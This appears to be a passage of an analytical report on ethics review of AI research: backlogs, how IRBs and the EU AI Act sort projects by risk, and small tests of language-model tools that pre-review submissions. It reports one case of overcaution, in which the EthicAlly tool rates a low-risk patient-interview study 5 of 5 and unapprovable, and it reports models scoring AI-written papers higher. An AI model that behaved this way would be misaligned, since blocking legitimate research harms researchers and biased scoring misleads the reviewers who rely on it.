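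Scientists in Uganda were concerned about delay before AI became common in research. Ssali, Poland and Seeley (2020), in *Experiences of research ethics committee members and scientists*, interviewed five scientists and five committee members there. The scientists worried about slow feedback, while the committee members worried about how much to pay volunteers and about storing samples for unknown future uses. Whether a committee seems backlogged thus depends partly on whether someone submits projects to it or reviews them. A later exploratory study, *Ethical review of AI health research* (2025), examined Ugandan committees' experience of reviewing AI projects. Because it was qualitative, it was suited to finding difficulties but not to measuring delay.

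The evidence for the longest recorded waits is anecdotal. Kombe, who leads a team building an AI tool for African ethics committees, describes approvals that take several months and in some cases three years, according to the SFA Foundation's *Rewriting ethical review rule book using artificial intelligence*. He adds that most reviewers are unpaid and have full-time jobs. He has a product to promote, but his explanation matches the Tanzanian committees' accounts.

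*Looking before we leap* (2022), a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain, examined the problems committees met when they reviewed AI and data science. It drew on workshops in May 2021 with 42 members of public and private AI research institutions and on interviews with eight experts. It found that many committees lacked the resources, expertise and training to deal with the risks, and that members, who are often unpaid volunteers, might not have time to review an application in full. The report came out a few weeks after the release of ChatGPT, so its evidence predates the wide use of language models in research. British turnaround times were as steady in 2021 as in 2025, which suggests that committees can lack expertise for years without getting slower.

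Kerasidou and colleagues report that participants at the Oxford workshop in March 2024 doubted that the existing system was fast enough for research in which AI tools change mid-project. The participants asked for rapid review and for a panel of experts that committees could consult.

Participants interviewed in several countries for *Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* described regulators and ethics committees that lacked the technical knowledge to judge AI systems. They said some tools were needlessly delayed and others escaped scrutiny altogether. One researcher thought that review boards were "trying to be too safe". A participant in Mexico said that companies without a law to follow either get approval abroad to gain credibility or simply launch, because no authority can stop them.

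### What company managers report

Company surveys in 2026 had far larger samples, but their questions were less precise. EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* summarises four of them.

IBM and the research firm Oxford Economics surveyed 2,000 senior technology executives in 33 places between January and April. In the survey, 77% said their organisation was adopting AI faster than it could govern it, and 70% said business teams deployed technology faster than IT could track. Both answers compare things that are hard to measure, and an executive could agree with either statement without having seen a project wait for review. IBM also sells software for governing AI, so a large gap is good for its business.

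OneTrust, another seller of such software, asked about delay more directly. In June and July, OneTrust and the research firm Sapio surveyed 1,200 senior managers at organisations with revenue of at least $100 million. 96% said governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one AI project in the previous year.

The figure includes any company where governance slowed or complicated at least one AI project, so it can be high even if governance affects few projects. If a company runs 30 AI projects in a year and each has a 10% chance of being slowed or complicated, the chance that at least one is affected is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. A company where governance holds up almost every project would give the same answer. Asking what share of projects waited, and for how long, would have distinguished the two. "Slowed or complicated" also covers a team that had to fill in one more form.

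More usefully, OneTrust also found that a third of the managers had seen staff turn to AI that the organisation had not approved, because the official route was too slow. In an EY survey of 202 senior AI executives, almost all said that their company had a formal AI policy, but 47% said that their organisation had bypassed its own process for an urgent deployment. EY sells advice on AI governance, but people rarely exaggerate such embarrassing admissions. In a KPMG survey of more than 1,750 senior leaders, only 24% had built risk management into their strategy and the whole life of their technology, so many companies may have no single review queue to measure.

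### Why records and reports disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from timing reviews from different starting points. A British researcher needs more than an ethics opinion to do a study in the NHS. In the first three months of 2026, the median time for the whole approval was 78 days for company-sponsored studies and 71 for others, according to the Health Research Authority's *HRA and HCRW Approval*. The ethics committees' median was 30 and 27 days. A committee can truthfully report taking about a month while the researcher complains of waiting ten or eleven weeks, and hiring more committee members would not shorten most of that wait.

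A median review time can also hide long waits for an expert. Suppose a board decides 100 studies in a quarter, taking seven days for each of 95 studies and 90 days for each of five AI projects that have to wait for an outside specialist. The median is seven days and the mean is about 11. The board's public figures would look excellent, even though everyone involved in the five AI projects would describe a serious backlog.

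Real boards have long tails like this. In one quarter at Indiana University, the median full-board approval took 14 days and the mean took 37, so a few studies must have taken very long. Boards do not cause every long wait, though. The slowest expedited study at Boston University took 108 days, but no expedited study spent more than 40 days in the board's office, so researchers must have held this one for at least 68. Some reports leave out the tail. Mount Sinai's quarterly dashboard has "No Outliers" in its title, so it could easily omit a project stuck waiting for the only available AI expert.

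Boards can also keep their times short by reviewing studies less closely. In the UK, the share of studies on the lighter track rose from 21% in 2022 to 30% in 2025. A committee that moves a tenth of its studies from a track that takes 31 days to one that takes 20 shortens its average by about a day without anyone reading faster. The UK increase may be harmless. The share was 33% in 2018, and the authority stopped screening studies for the lighter track because moving them to full meetings annoyed applicants. It also promised guidance and training for committee members. But turnaround times would look the same if committees were now approving studies on the lighter track that needed a full meeting, so they can't rule that out.

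Satisfaction surveys have the same limit. At Boston University, 91% of the researchers who answered a survey in the first half of 2026 found the review time acceptable. Researchers can judge speed well, but they are unlikely to notice a question the board failed to ask, and have little reason to complain if they do.

The records also leave out projects that never applied for review. Nearly half of the executives EY surveyed belonged to organisations that had bypassed their own review at least once. In research, the Ada Lovelace Institute points out that much AI work uses public or repurposed datasets, which many ethics rules exempt. It also cites a sixfold rise in AI papers on one open archive between 2015 and 2020. British committees gave fewer opinions in 2020 than in 2018. They review only health and social care research, but the contrast suggests that a lot of AI work happens outside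 the bodies that count submissions.

Long enough waits shorten a review queue by driving projects away. Employees turn to unapproved tools when approval takes too long, and device makers drop products. A committee that receives fewer submissions after a year of long waits should find out what happened to the missing projects before concluding that it has enough staff.

Better records would do much to show whether review bodies are backlogged. Kerasidou and colleagues report that Oxford's university committee is setting up a register of studies that develop or use AI, to track review outcomes and the problems that come up. To measure a backlog, such a register would also need four dates for each study: when it arrived, when the board sent it to an expert, when the expert replied and when the board decided. With these, a board could compare AI projects with others at the same level of review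 and see whether the expert, the committee or the researchers caused the delay. Boards already hold most of these dates in their submission software. The date a study went to an outside expert is the most likely to be missing, since it may exist only in someone's email.

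## How often the sorting goes wrong

To find out whether a board sorts well, someone has to re-sort projects that have already gone through triage and compare the results.

No agreed standard exists for judging whether a project was sorted correctly. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that HHS look into ways of measuring how well review boards protect people, such as peer audits and mock protocols. According to HHS, no validated measures exist. Researchers have therefore compared sorters' decisions with those of a review board, with the government's decision charts or with one another, so an "error rate" in this field is usually a rate of disagreement.

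### What a low classification saves

Sorters are most likely to err towards light review when a low classification saves them something and nobody checks it. The rules differ a lot on both points.

Under Brigham Young University's *Exempt Review* policy, only the board can decide that a study is exempt. Other American universities have tried online forms that let the investigator decide. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider decides whether its own system is high-risk. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost a company of 50 people €216,000 to €319,000 for one product in the first year, according to *Risky Business or Safe Bets* (2026), a report by the appliedAI Institute, a German nonprofit that helps companies adopt AI.

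| Decision | Who makes it | What a low classification saves them | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption by the board | Board staff or members | A longer review | Federal regulators, if a problem surfaces |
| Exemption by online form | The investigator | The wait for the board | The board, from the stored answers |
| Not high-risk under the AI Act | The provider | Possibly hundreds of thousands of euros | National authorities, after sale |

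Authorities can sample the EU database for AI providers that wrongly claimed an exception, but they won't find providers there that wrongly decided their use is not on the Act's list at all, because those providers register nothing.

### Investigators deciding their own exemptions

The Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of ten American agencies and 154 institutions that receive federal research money, tested letting researchers classify their own studies between 2014 and 2017. It turned the government's decision charts into an online form called a wizard. The pilot covered 542 studies from ten volunteer universities, and each university's board reviewed the same studies independently. Researchers took less than 15 minutes on average to complete the form, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Using an Automated Wizard to Process Minimal-Risk Research*, an account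 by the wizard's designers.

The wizard fully processed only 264 of the 542 studies. It flagged about 30% because they involved children, prisoners, an instructor's own students or some other complication. It flagged another 120 because investigators' answers suggested they had trouble with the federal definitions of "research" and "human subjects".

The wizard agreed with the board on 81% of the 264, which leaves about 50 disagreements. The designers attribute at least 10 of these to universities with stricter rules than the government's, and up to 23 to investigators who misunderstood the exempt categories. They say agreement might have been as high as 94% without these two groups. Leaving out the first group is fair, but the misunderstandings should count if the aim is to learn how well investigators classify their own work. With only the first group left out, agreement is about 85%.

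The direction of the disagreements matters more than their number. If the wizard sent 50 harmless studies to the board, it wasted some reviewers' time, but if it exempted 50 that needed review, all 50 were missed. The designers don't report how many disagreements went each way. They do report a serious gap. The wizard did not properly screen for sensitive topics, such as crime or drug use, when the data could identify people. The drug-dealing version of Project A, the interview study with AI transcription, could have missed board review as a result. The revised wizard sends such studies to the board.

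The pilot could not test whether investigators shade their answers, because the board reviewed every study anyway and investigators gained little from a low classification. They gain more when the form's decision is final. The answers may also be hard to check later. Iowa State University's exemption wizard uses closed questions and requires no written explanations, so it is quick to fill in but leaves a checker with little to read except the researcher's yes-or-no answers.

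### Boards checked against the official charts

In the pilot, the board's decision counted as the right answer. Hall, Feske and colleagues (2020) tested the boards themselves in *Assessing the Quality and Performance of Institutional Review Boards*. They used the government's decision charts to determine the correct level of review for each of 313 approved protocols.

| Level of review the protocol received | Protocols | Agreement with the charts |
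|---|---|---|
| Full board | 140 | 97.8% |
| Expedited | 113 | 93.8% |
| Exempt | 60 | 75% |

Ten of the 60 exempt protocols should have had a review, six by the expedited route and four by the full board. That is about 17%, but with a sample this small the true share could be from about 9% to 28%. Conducting such research without a board's approval counts as serious noncompliance. Hall and colleagues concluded that exempt protocols need more scrutiny.

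Even a small error rate among exempt studies can mean many missed cases because so many studies are exempt. A board with Boston University's mix would have about 80 exempt studies and nine full-board studies in a quarter. If it wrongly exempted studies at the rate Hall and colleagues found, about five of the 80 should have gone to the full board, and it would have missed more than a third of the studies that belonged there. This estimate rests on four protocols, so it could easily be off by a factor of two. The charts also show only whether a study met the conditions for a lighter route, and a study can fail them without being dangerous.

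Even the most thorough reviews often fall short of the rules. *Much Remains for IRBs to Learn About Performance Measurement*, a trade article, cites a review of 104 protocols that 20 boards at ten leading academic medical centres had approved. Only 20% of the protocols met all eight federal approval criteria, and 57% of the boards' reviews did not address how the risks compared with the benefits.

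### The same study at 14 hospitals

Boards also disagree with each other. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) followed a single study through 14 American hospitals. In that study, nurses used pocket cards to record operational failures over ten shifts. The coordinating centre sent every hospital the same protocol, with templates for the application and the consent form.

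One hospital accepted the approval that the coordinating university's board had given. Of the 13 boards that reviewed the study themselves, 11 used expedited review and two sent it to a full meeting. Two of these boards picked at random would have chosen the same level of review 72% of the time. This was a low-risk study with identical paperwork, and Patel and colleagues present it as a success for the templates. Boards would presumably differ more over a trial of an AI model, for which they have less precedent.

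The single-board rule has since hidden much of this disagreement, because nobody learns what the other boards would have decided.

Patel and colleagues also recount a case in which the regulator overruled a board. A project in Michigan aimed to cut bloodstream infections from central lines, the tubes that deliver drugs into large veins. The board at Johns Hopkins considered it exempt from further review. After the team published its results, the federal office for research protections said that Hopkins and the participating hospitals should have obtained full-board approval and patients' consent. The office caught the error only because the study was prominent, and too late for the patients who had taken part.

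### More exemptions at veterans' hospitals

If sorters exempt too many studies, harm to participants might rise along with exemptions. The best data on this come from Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals, where compliance officers audit consent forms every year and each research protocol every three years. *Impact of the Revised Common Rule on Enhancing Human Research Subject Protections* (Tsan, 2025) uses audits from 107 to 109 sites to compare the years before and after the 2019 changes to the federal rules. Exempt studies rose from 6.1% of active protocols in 2016 to 21.9% in 2024.

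Tsan, who also worked on the chart study, concludes that the new rules cut researchers' burden but appeared to weaken protection. The cut in burden is clear, but the conclusion about protection depends on measures that changed very little. Missing consent documents rose from 0.03% of those audited in 2016 to 0.12% in 2024, but the rate had already reached about 0.1% in 2018, before the new rules applied. Missing privacy authorisations rose from 0.56% to 0.85%, and most of that rise did come after the rules applied. Serious unexpected harms linked to research showed no significant trend.

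None of these measures detects wrongly exempted studies well. A harm is counted only when a board has judged it serious, unexpected and related to the research, and an exempt study usually has no board following it. Over nine years and about 31,000 protocol audits, the auditors found one non-exempt study that had run without a board's approval. If one in six of the 3,170 exempt studies in 2024 had needed review, more than 500 would have been wrongly exempted that year. Veterans' hospitals may sort much better than that, but it seems more likely that the audits do not reopen exemption decisions.

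### Classifying AI systems under the AI Act

Sorting under the AI Act has a shorter record, and most of the early tests used drafts of the law. In March 2023 appliedAI, the initiative that the German nonprofit grew out of, published *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*. The report classified 106 systems from a public library of business uses, using a method that appliedAI had developed with partner companies.

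| Classification | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Possibly prohibited | 1 | 1% |
| High-risk | 19 | 18% |
| Low-risk | 44 | 42% |
| Unclear | 42 | 40% |

The 40% is the share of systems that people who had studied the draft could not classify, so it measures the law's vagueness more than anyone's mistakes. Thirteen of the 14 marketing and sales systems were low-risk and nine of the ten for human resources were high-risk, but seven of the ten in accounting and finance were unclear. The term "safety component" was a common source of confusion. Software that predicts when a machine will need repair is often not part of the machine, so it was unclear whether it could count as a component. It was also unclear whether an AI system is still a safety component if a backup prevents harm when it fails.

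appliedAI assumed that companies in doubt would tend to choose the high-risk class to be safe, which is the opposite of what the savings from a low classification would suggest. When it discussed the unclear cases with European institutions, it concluded that most of them could be low-risk. Its collection had grown to 641 systems by September 2024, according to appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* (2024), but the institute warns that the analysis dates from 2023 and does not consider the later exception for listed uses.

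In *Tough Decisions*, Hanif, Constantino and colleagues (2023) gave 16 people, seven with legal training and nine with technical backgrounds, eight short descriptions of AI systems. The draft Act itself covered four of these as examples, such as a spam filter, so those four had a right answer. Each person classified four systems unaided and then the other four using a set of guiding questions.

The participants got 65.6% of the clear cases right on their own and 71.9% with the aid, a set of questions. Hanif and colleagues consider the aid useful, especially for people who don't know the law. But each figure covers only 32 answers, so the improvement is from 21 right to 23, and everyone used the aid second, after some practice. People with legal training got only 10 of 14 clear cases right without the aid. On the four hard cases, agreement between participants was weak without the aid (0.23)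 and weaker with it (0.09), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

These participants spent about a minute and a half on each case and had no stake in the answer. A company that could face a fine will take longer and may hire a lawyer, so it should do better, but it also has a financial interest in a particular answer.

The people who fill in these forms at work are mostly engineers and product managers. *Self-Service or Not* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026) observed 11 employees of a large industrial company as they classified their own AI systems with an online tool based on the final Act, then logged 67 more who used it alone. The study examined where people struggled and what help they used, and was not designed to measure accuracy.

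On the question about banned practices, several of the 11 considered how someone might misuse the system instead of its intended use, and often misclassified it as a result. That error puts a system in too high a risk category, but other errors could put it in too low a one. For example, an engineer who knows the term "safety component" from EU machinery law may apply that definition without noticing that the AI Act defines the term differently. To answer the question about regulated products, users also had to know which of 20 EU product laws require an outside assessment, which Schnitzer and colleagues think is more than most practitioners can be expected to know.

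Only half of those who answered a follow-up survey felt confident using the tool without help. The larger group of 67 rated being able to contact an expert as the most valuable support on offer, yet only six clicked the button to do so. Someone who has misread a term without noticing has no reason to contact one.

Experts also miss high-risk systems. In *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act*, Hauer, Krafft and colleagues (2023) used a mixed team to classify systems under drafts of the Act. Only the computer scientists recognised some of the high-risk cases, and only the legal scholar recognised others.

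### A quarter of German startups

The largest recent count, by the appliedAI Institute, covered 628 German AI startups and 2,451 uses of their products. Five language models classified the risk of each use by vote, based on descriptions drawn from the startups' public material. Two human reviewers then checked the output but could not place 69 startups. Of the other 559 startups, 142 (25.4%) were high-risk, 147 had transparency duties, and 270 were low-risk.

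The institute compares the 25.4% with the Commission's 2021 estimate that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk, and concludes that the estimate does not hold for German startups. But the 25.4% is a share of startups, each classed by its riskiest use, while the Commission estimated a share of applications. The average startup has about four uses, so if 7% of uses were high-risk and spread randomly across startups, about a quarter of startups would have at least one. Uses within a company tend to resemble each other, so the true share of uses is probably higher than 7%, but it may still be within the Commission's range. The institute also ignored the exception for listed uses, which would move some systems to a lower risk class.

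The reviewers kept the models' classification for 501 of the 559 startups, or 89.6%. Of the 58 they changed, they lowered 57, mostly from high-risk to low-risk. They found no high-risk startup that the models had placed in a lower class. Taken at face value, the models caught every high-risk startup and cleared 87% of the rest, which is better than the sorter in the earlier arithmetic. But the reviewers started from the models' answers, so they had little reason to look for problems in startups already labeled low-risk. Automation bias may explain the absence of missed cases as much as good sorting does.

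### The case for letting people sort their own projects

Defenders of self-classification argue that no outside body could sort every project, and that trying would take reviewers away from the projects that need them. Temple University's *IRB Wizard* page says its pilot aims to free board resources by letting investigators make their own exemption decisions. One American board went further and let staff certify that a project was quality improvement and therefore not research. *Self-Certification Tool Formalizes Process to Decide Between QI and Research* reports that formal submissions then dropped sharply. The drop is a real gain if the missing projects were in fact quality improvement, but submissions would have dropped in the same way if some project owners had simply learned which answers avoided the paperwork.

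The owner of a project also knows things that an outsider does not, and legal skill cannot make up for missing facts. Most of the startups that the institute could not classify had left out some deciding fact. One sold motion-tracking software to sports organisations and clinics, and the reviewers could not tell whether it could identify individuals. The institute also gives the example of shift-planning software, which might be low-risk if it works from expected customer numbers but could easily be high-risk if it works from employees' characteristics.

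But the institute's count weakens the claim that outsiders can't do the sorting. The institute, a single nonprofit, classified most of a country's AI startups from public information, using language models for the first pass. An authority could do something similar and write only to the companies whose class was unclear from their descriptions.

Boards got about one exemption in six wrong, and lawyers misclassified almost a third of the easy AI cases, so handing the sorting to professionals would not by itself solve the problem. The error rates are also strong evidence against asking project owners to apply legal terms. Much of the trouble in the exemption pilot and at the industrial company came from terms such as "human subjects" and "safety component". An investigator can reliably say whether the recordings identify the speakers, and an engineer can say whether a person could be hurt if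 the software fails. A form can collect those facts and apply the definitions automatically.

A board could also find out with little work whether it has a problem. When risky projects are very rare among those it has cleared, random checks take years to find one. But if one in six exempt studies is wrongly classified, a board that re-reads 17 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one of the errors.

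## Tests of AI tools that read submissions

A language model, unlike a form, could read the whole submission, find the deciding facts in the protocol and catch answers that contradict it. Researchers have proposed or built several such tools for research ethics boards and have run small tests of a few. The tests give some evidence that models can find facts and spot common ethical issues, but almost none that they can judge whether a risk is acceptable.

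### How the tools would work

The most detailed design comes from Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues (2025), in *Chat-IRB?*. They propose that each board adapt a general language model to its own work, and they call for pilot studies.

The adaptation starts with *fine-tuning*, which continues a model's training on a narrower set of texts. Porsdam Mann and colleagues would fine-tune the model first on regulations and the research-ethics literature, then on the board's own past submissions, questions to researchers, minutes and decision letters. They would also add *retrieval*, in which software turns each document in the board's library into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software then finds the passages whose numbers are most similar to those of a question and gives them to the model with the question. This lets a board update the tool by adding a document, and lets a reviewer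 check the passage behind an answer. After launch, the board would compare the tool's output with its own final decisions and train the model further on the differences.

Project C, the trial in which a model's output decides which emergency patients doctors see first, shows what a tool that reads submissions might do at each stage.

1. It checks the submission for completeness, and finds that the protocol mentions a monitoring plan that nobody attached.
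2. It suggests a level of review. Here that is the full board, because the model changes patients' care.
3. It writes a summary of the aims, methods, ethical issues and relevant precedents, with a tentative weighing of risks and benefits.
4. It drafts comments for the reviewers to edit, such as a question about how nurses can overrule the ranking.
5. It compares the board's proposed conditions with past decisions, and points out that the board required a threshold for stopping a similar trial last year but has not required one here.

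Completeness checks and summaries mostly require a model to extract facts. Drafting useful comments also requires spotting issues the applicant did not mention, and suggesting a level of review requires judging whether the risk is minimal. A tool could be good at extracting facts and poor at judging risk, so a test of one ability is weak evidence about the others.

### Help for applicants before they submit

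A tool can also help applicants without changing the board's procedures. *EthicAlly* (Grohmann, 2025) describes a working prototype for social scientists. Grohmann chairs the ethics committee of the Ludwig Boltzmann Gesellschaft, an Austrian research organisation. Austrian law does not require ethics review of social science, and many researchers there have trouble finding a committee that will review their work.

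A researcher enters a field, a country and a proposal on a web page. The software sends them with fixed instructions to Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model. Within a minute it returns a report that checks the proposal against the main codes of research ethics, lists issues with suggested fixes and gives a risk score from 1 to 5. Grohmann had the model write the first version of its instructions, reasoning that it could best identify the information it needed.

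Better submissions would save boards time. In the earlier queueing example, cutting the share of submissions that reviewers send back from 20% to 10% turned a queue that never settled into a six-day wait. Applicants could get this benefit from a tool that only finds missing documents and contradictions.

They could also pick a bad tool. *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review of research applications* (Hosseini, Eisenman and colleagues, 2026) cites a preliminary review of 42 custom chatbots that offer help with ethics applications. Only four had any training for the purpose, and only five could describe what a review board does, which research it reviews and what informed consent normally requires.

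### Extracting facts

The models in the tests below all date from 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since replaced them with stronger ones. Current models would therefore probably make errors less often than these tests found. Repeating the tests with newer models would not fix the weaknesses in the test design.

Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, tested whether GPT-4 and GPT-4o could extract information from Japanese research documents. The team, mostly from Hokkaido University, wrote four sets of instructions. One asked for the study's aims and background, and another for its design. The other two asked for the risks and benefits to participants, one from the protocol and one from the consent form. They ran each set ten times on each model, for 80 runs in all.

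| Item | GPT-4o, fully right | GPT-4, fully right |
|---|---|---|
| Aims and background | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Study design | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Risks and benefits, from the protocol | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Risks and benefits, from the consent form | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The other runs were partly right. Every run used documents from the same fictional cancer trial, published by Japan's health ministry to train reviewers, so these figures measure consistency more than accuracy. A model that handles one protocol perfectly ten times may fail on another. One person marked all the answers against the original text, and the team had no human reviewers' results for comparison. The instructions also told the models which numbered sections contained the risks and benefits, which made those tasks easier.

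The models sometimes shortened "trastuzumab BS" to "trastuzumab", an error that would matter to a board. In Japan, "BS" marks a biosimilar, another manufacturer's close copy of a biological drug. A reviewer checking safety data needs to know which product the patients will get.

GPT-4o's answers in the pilot also depended on the instructions. With the detailed instructions, it listed the same two benefits to participants in every run. When the researchers only told it that it was a board member and asked for the benefits, it listed between three and eight. The extra ones included compensation for health risks and the protection of personal information, which are safeguards for participants. A reviewer who trusted the longer list would count these safeguards as benefits when weighing the trial's risks.

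A better-designed test, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review*, used participant information sheets from six clinical trial applications. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ChatGPT-4o and Microsoft Copilot were given 32 standard queries to check the sheets against the standards of Britain's Health Research Authority, and two blinded reviewers assessed the answers. Claude was the most accurate and found more departures from the guidance than the other two. Checking these sheets is close to the job a board would give such a tool, but six applications are too few to estimate how often it would miss a problem.

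*Large Language Model–Assisted Review of Clinical Trial Informed Consent for Data Reuse* covers whether patients' consent allows researchers to use their data again, which matters for Project B because it trains a model on past hospital scans. GPT-4.1 with retrieval was right about 80% of the time on average, and changing how much text the software retrieved at once changed accuracy by only two percentage points. That may be good enough to save a reviewer some reading, but it is poor for sorting studies by level of review, which often depends on several facts at once. If the level depends on three facts, and the tool gets each right 80% of the time, it will get all three right about half the time.

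Hosseini and colleagues describe a test at the University of Pittsburgh in which OpenAI and Google models screened animal-research protocols for common mistakes before human experts reviewed them. The models averaged a precision of 80% or more, meaning that at least four in five of the errors they flagged were real. False flags do little harm, because an applicant can dismiss one in seconds. The models had trouble with tables, such as those classifying drugs or an animal's pain. Precision does not measure how many real errors the models missed, which a board would need to know before letting its staff stop looking for them.

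### Spotting ethical issues

Early tests of whether models could spot ethical issues showed that they could list the standard concerns. Mori, Watanabe and Kosugi (2025), in *Exploring ethical considerations in medical research*, put 11 short questions to an early version of ChatGPT, which could not handle a full research plan. Asked about a study that would test the blood and memory of dementia patients, it raised consent and privacy, but also the use of placebos, which the study did not involve. Two ethics experts discussed the answers but did not score them.

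Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan gave four models seven case studies. Each model found several of the ethical issues in each case, but there were key omissions, according to Porsdam Mann and colleagues. Grohmann reports that the models could usually fill a gap when the researchers asked a further question, such as how the consent form should look, but a reviewer would have to notice the gap to know to ask.

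The same pair also gave ChatGPT, Poe Assistant and Google Bard ten cases that a review board might face. The American Dental Association's *Streamlining research proposal review process with AI* appears to describe this test, and reports that the tools effectively identified violations, conflicts of interest and vulnerable groups. But Hosseini and colleagues point out that the pair did not evaluate the quality of the answers, that the risk assessments were incomplete or inconsistent, and that no tool could consistently handle the rules on how many members must attend a meeting.

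Grohmann tested EthicAlly on 25 fictional proposals, each with a planted ethical problem. ChatGPT-4o wrote the proposals, in some cases with instructions to hide the problem as someone trying to deceive a committee would. The problems ranged from missing translations to disguised conversion therapy for gay participants. EthicAlly found 24 of the 25 planted problems.

The result is strong, but the test was fairly easy. Grohmann built the tool, commissioned the proposals and judged the answers. For the test to work, a generated proposal has to contain the fact that reveals the problem, which a real applicant may leave out. The score also doesn't count false alarms, so a tool could find every planted problem by criticising everything.

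Walsh and Mustafaraj's *Comparing Human and LLM Ethical Analyses* used a real proposal and human reviewers. The proposed study would collect YouTube and TikTok videos about "Sephora kids", children who promote beauty products online. Two trained ethicists reviewed the 1,700-word proposal independently. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each reviewed it five times, with nearly the same instructions. The researchers then recorded which issues appeared in each of the 12 reports.

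| Issue | Ethicists (of 2) | GPT-4o reports (of 5) | Claude reports (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Vulnerability of the children | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Bias in the data | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Reason for not seeking consent | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Harm to the community | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Bias in who is studied | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Data security | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Whether the methods can answer the question | 1 | 0 | 2 |
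| Whether this is human subjects research at all | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The ethicists raised 12 issues in total (the paper's text gives 11, but its lists add up to 12) and agreed on only three. All ten model reports included those three. The average model report contained about six of the 12, while one ethicist raised five and the other ten. On this proposal, a single run of either model therefore found about as many of these issues as the ethicist who raised fewer. The models also raised data security, which neither ethicist mentioned.

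The last row of the table matters most for sorting, because a board has to review a project only if it counts as research on human subjects. Only one of the ethicists raised that issue, possibly because the prompt listed common concerns such as consent and privacy but not the study's legal status. A board that wants help with triage would have to ask for it directly.

The two models also missed different problems. GPT-4o flagged bias in who is studied every time, and Claude never did. Running one model five times would not have revealed this, so a board seeking a second opinion would do better to use a different model than to rerun the same one.

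### Judging whether a risk is acceptable

Spotting an issue is easier than deciding how much it matters. A real review board had already found the proposal about beauty videos exempt, after its staff checked the precautions. A list of a dozen concerns doesn't contradict that decision, because researchers can address most concerns in a sentence or two.

Reviewers also need time to consider the concerns these tools list. Each model produced six to nine issues in every run, and Hey and colleagues suspect that the number depends more on the usual length of a chatbot's answer than on the ethics of the proposal. If so, a questionnaire about commuting would get about as many comments as a trial in an emergency department. At eight comments per submission and three minutes per comment, a board that receives 40 submissions a month would spend 16 hours a month considering the comments.

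EthicAlly gives a risk score, and one of Grohmann's examples shows what can go wrong. A surgeon wants to interview up to 20 of his own patients about their recovery from joint replacement. The tool correctly identified that patients may not feel free to refuse the doctor who treats them. It then scored the study's risk 5 out of 5 and called it unapprovable in its current form, although its own list of fixes included the obvious one of having someone else recruit and interview the patients. It also suggested considering whether to exclude patients whose pain medication might impair their judgement, which could rule out many people who have just had a joint replaced.

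The one planted problem that EthicAlly missed was also a matter of judgement. The proposal offered homeless people incentives to join the labour market. Grohmann saw this as an attempt to push people into a conventional way of life, but the tool initially assessed it as harmless. Grohmann concedes that many human reviewers would have done the same. A test needs a right answer, and ethicists do not all agree on one for questions like this.

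The Hokkaido pilot did not test judgement, which was left for a later test. AI review of scientific papers and software has been tested more, and the results suggest two problems to look for. One is favouritism towards AI-written text. In the simulated peer review of *LLM-REVal* (2025), models gave higher scores to papers that models had written. Boards that already suspect that AI wrote some of their protocols would have reason to worry if a model then suggested the level of review.

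The other problem is unforeseen cases. *AI-assisted pre-review of open-source software submissions* (2026) reports on a conference that used AI to check submissions against written criteria. The AI applied the criteria faithfully, so it tended to differ from human judgement in cases that the people who wrote them had not anticipated, for example over software licences. New kinds of AI project are likely to be such cases. The organisers let the AI make suggestions but left the scores and decisions to people.

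A board could still test a tool's judgement without settling what is ethically right. The board could take 100 old submissions, have several experienced reviewers choose a level of review for each, and see whether the tool disagrees with them more often than they disagree with one another. The comparison would be most informative for submissions that later caused trouble, because the board knows how those turned out.

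### Missed cases and automation bias

Hosseini and colleagues argue that a model's error in ethics review can injure someone before anyone notices. Boards do not publish submissions, so outsiders cannot catch the error as they might in a published paper. The researchers cite the death of Ellen Roche, a volunteer in a 2001 trial at Johns Hopkins, after an inadequate review of the literature on the study drug's risks. An AI summary that played down a drug's risks could contribute to another such death.

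Roche's investigator and board made their mistake without AI, and a tool that searched the literature might have found what they missed. Hosseini and colleagues argue that human errors do not justify tools that introduce more errors or different ones. They are right about more errors, but a tool that makes different errors can be useful. A reviewer and a tool that miss different things catch more together than either does alone, as long as the reviewer keeps looking for problems.

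Automation bias can make reviewers less attentive to problems that a tool misses. Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 80 of every 100 serious problems, and a tool catches 70. If the reviewer accepts every correct flag and still catches 80% of the 30 problems the tool missed, they find 94 together. If the reviewer checks only what the tool flagged, they find 70, fewer than the reviewer would find alone. In this example, the tool makes the review worse only if the reviewer catches less than a third of the problems it missed. Reviewers could therefore become much less attentive before the tool did net harm, but a board would not know how inattentive they had become unless it measured this.

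People do let AI-made errors through. Hosseini and colleagues mention a published paper with an AI-generated image of a rat with unusual genitals, which got past the authors, editors and reviewers before the journal retracted it. But the case does not show that relying on AI had made the reviewers careless. Testing that requires comparing reviewers who use the tool with similar reviewers who don't. Such experiments are practical. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) covers a randomised experiment at ICML, a large machine-learning conference. A group of ethics boards could run a similar experiment by giving half of their reviewers an AI report that deliberately leaves out a serious problem in the submission, and counting how many reviewers in each half found it.

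Porsdam Mann and colleagues accept that members may defer to a tool that sounds authoritative. They recommend training, clear rules on when human judgement takes precedence, and reminders in the output that the tool can be wrong. EthicAlly opens every report with such a disclaimer, but Grohmann does not rule out that some users will mistake the report for a real review. Reminders are easy to add, but people soon stop reading a warning that appears every time.

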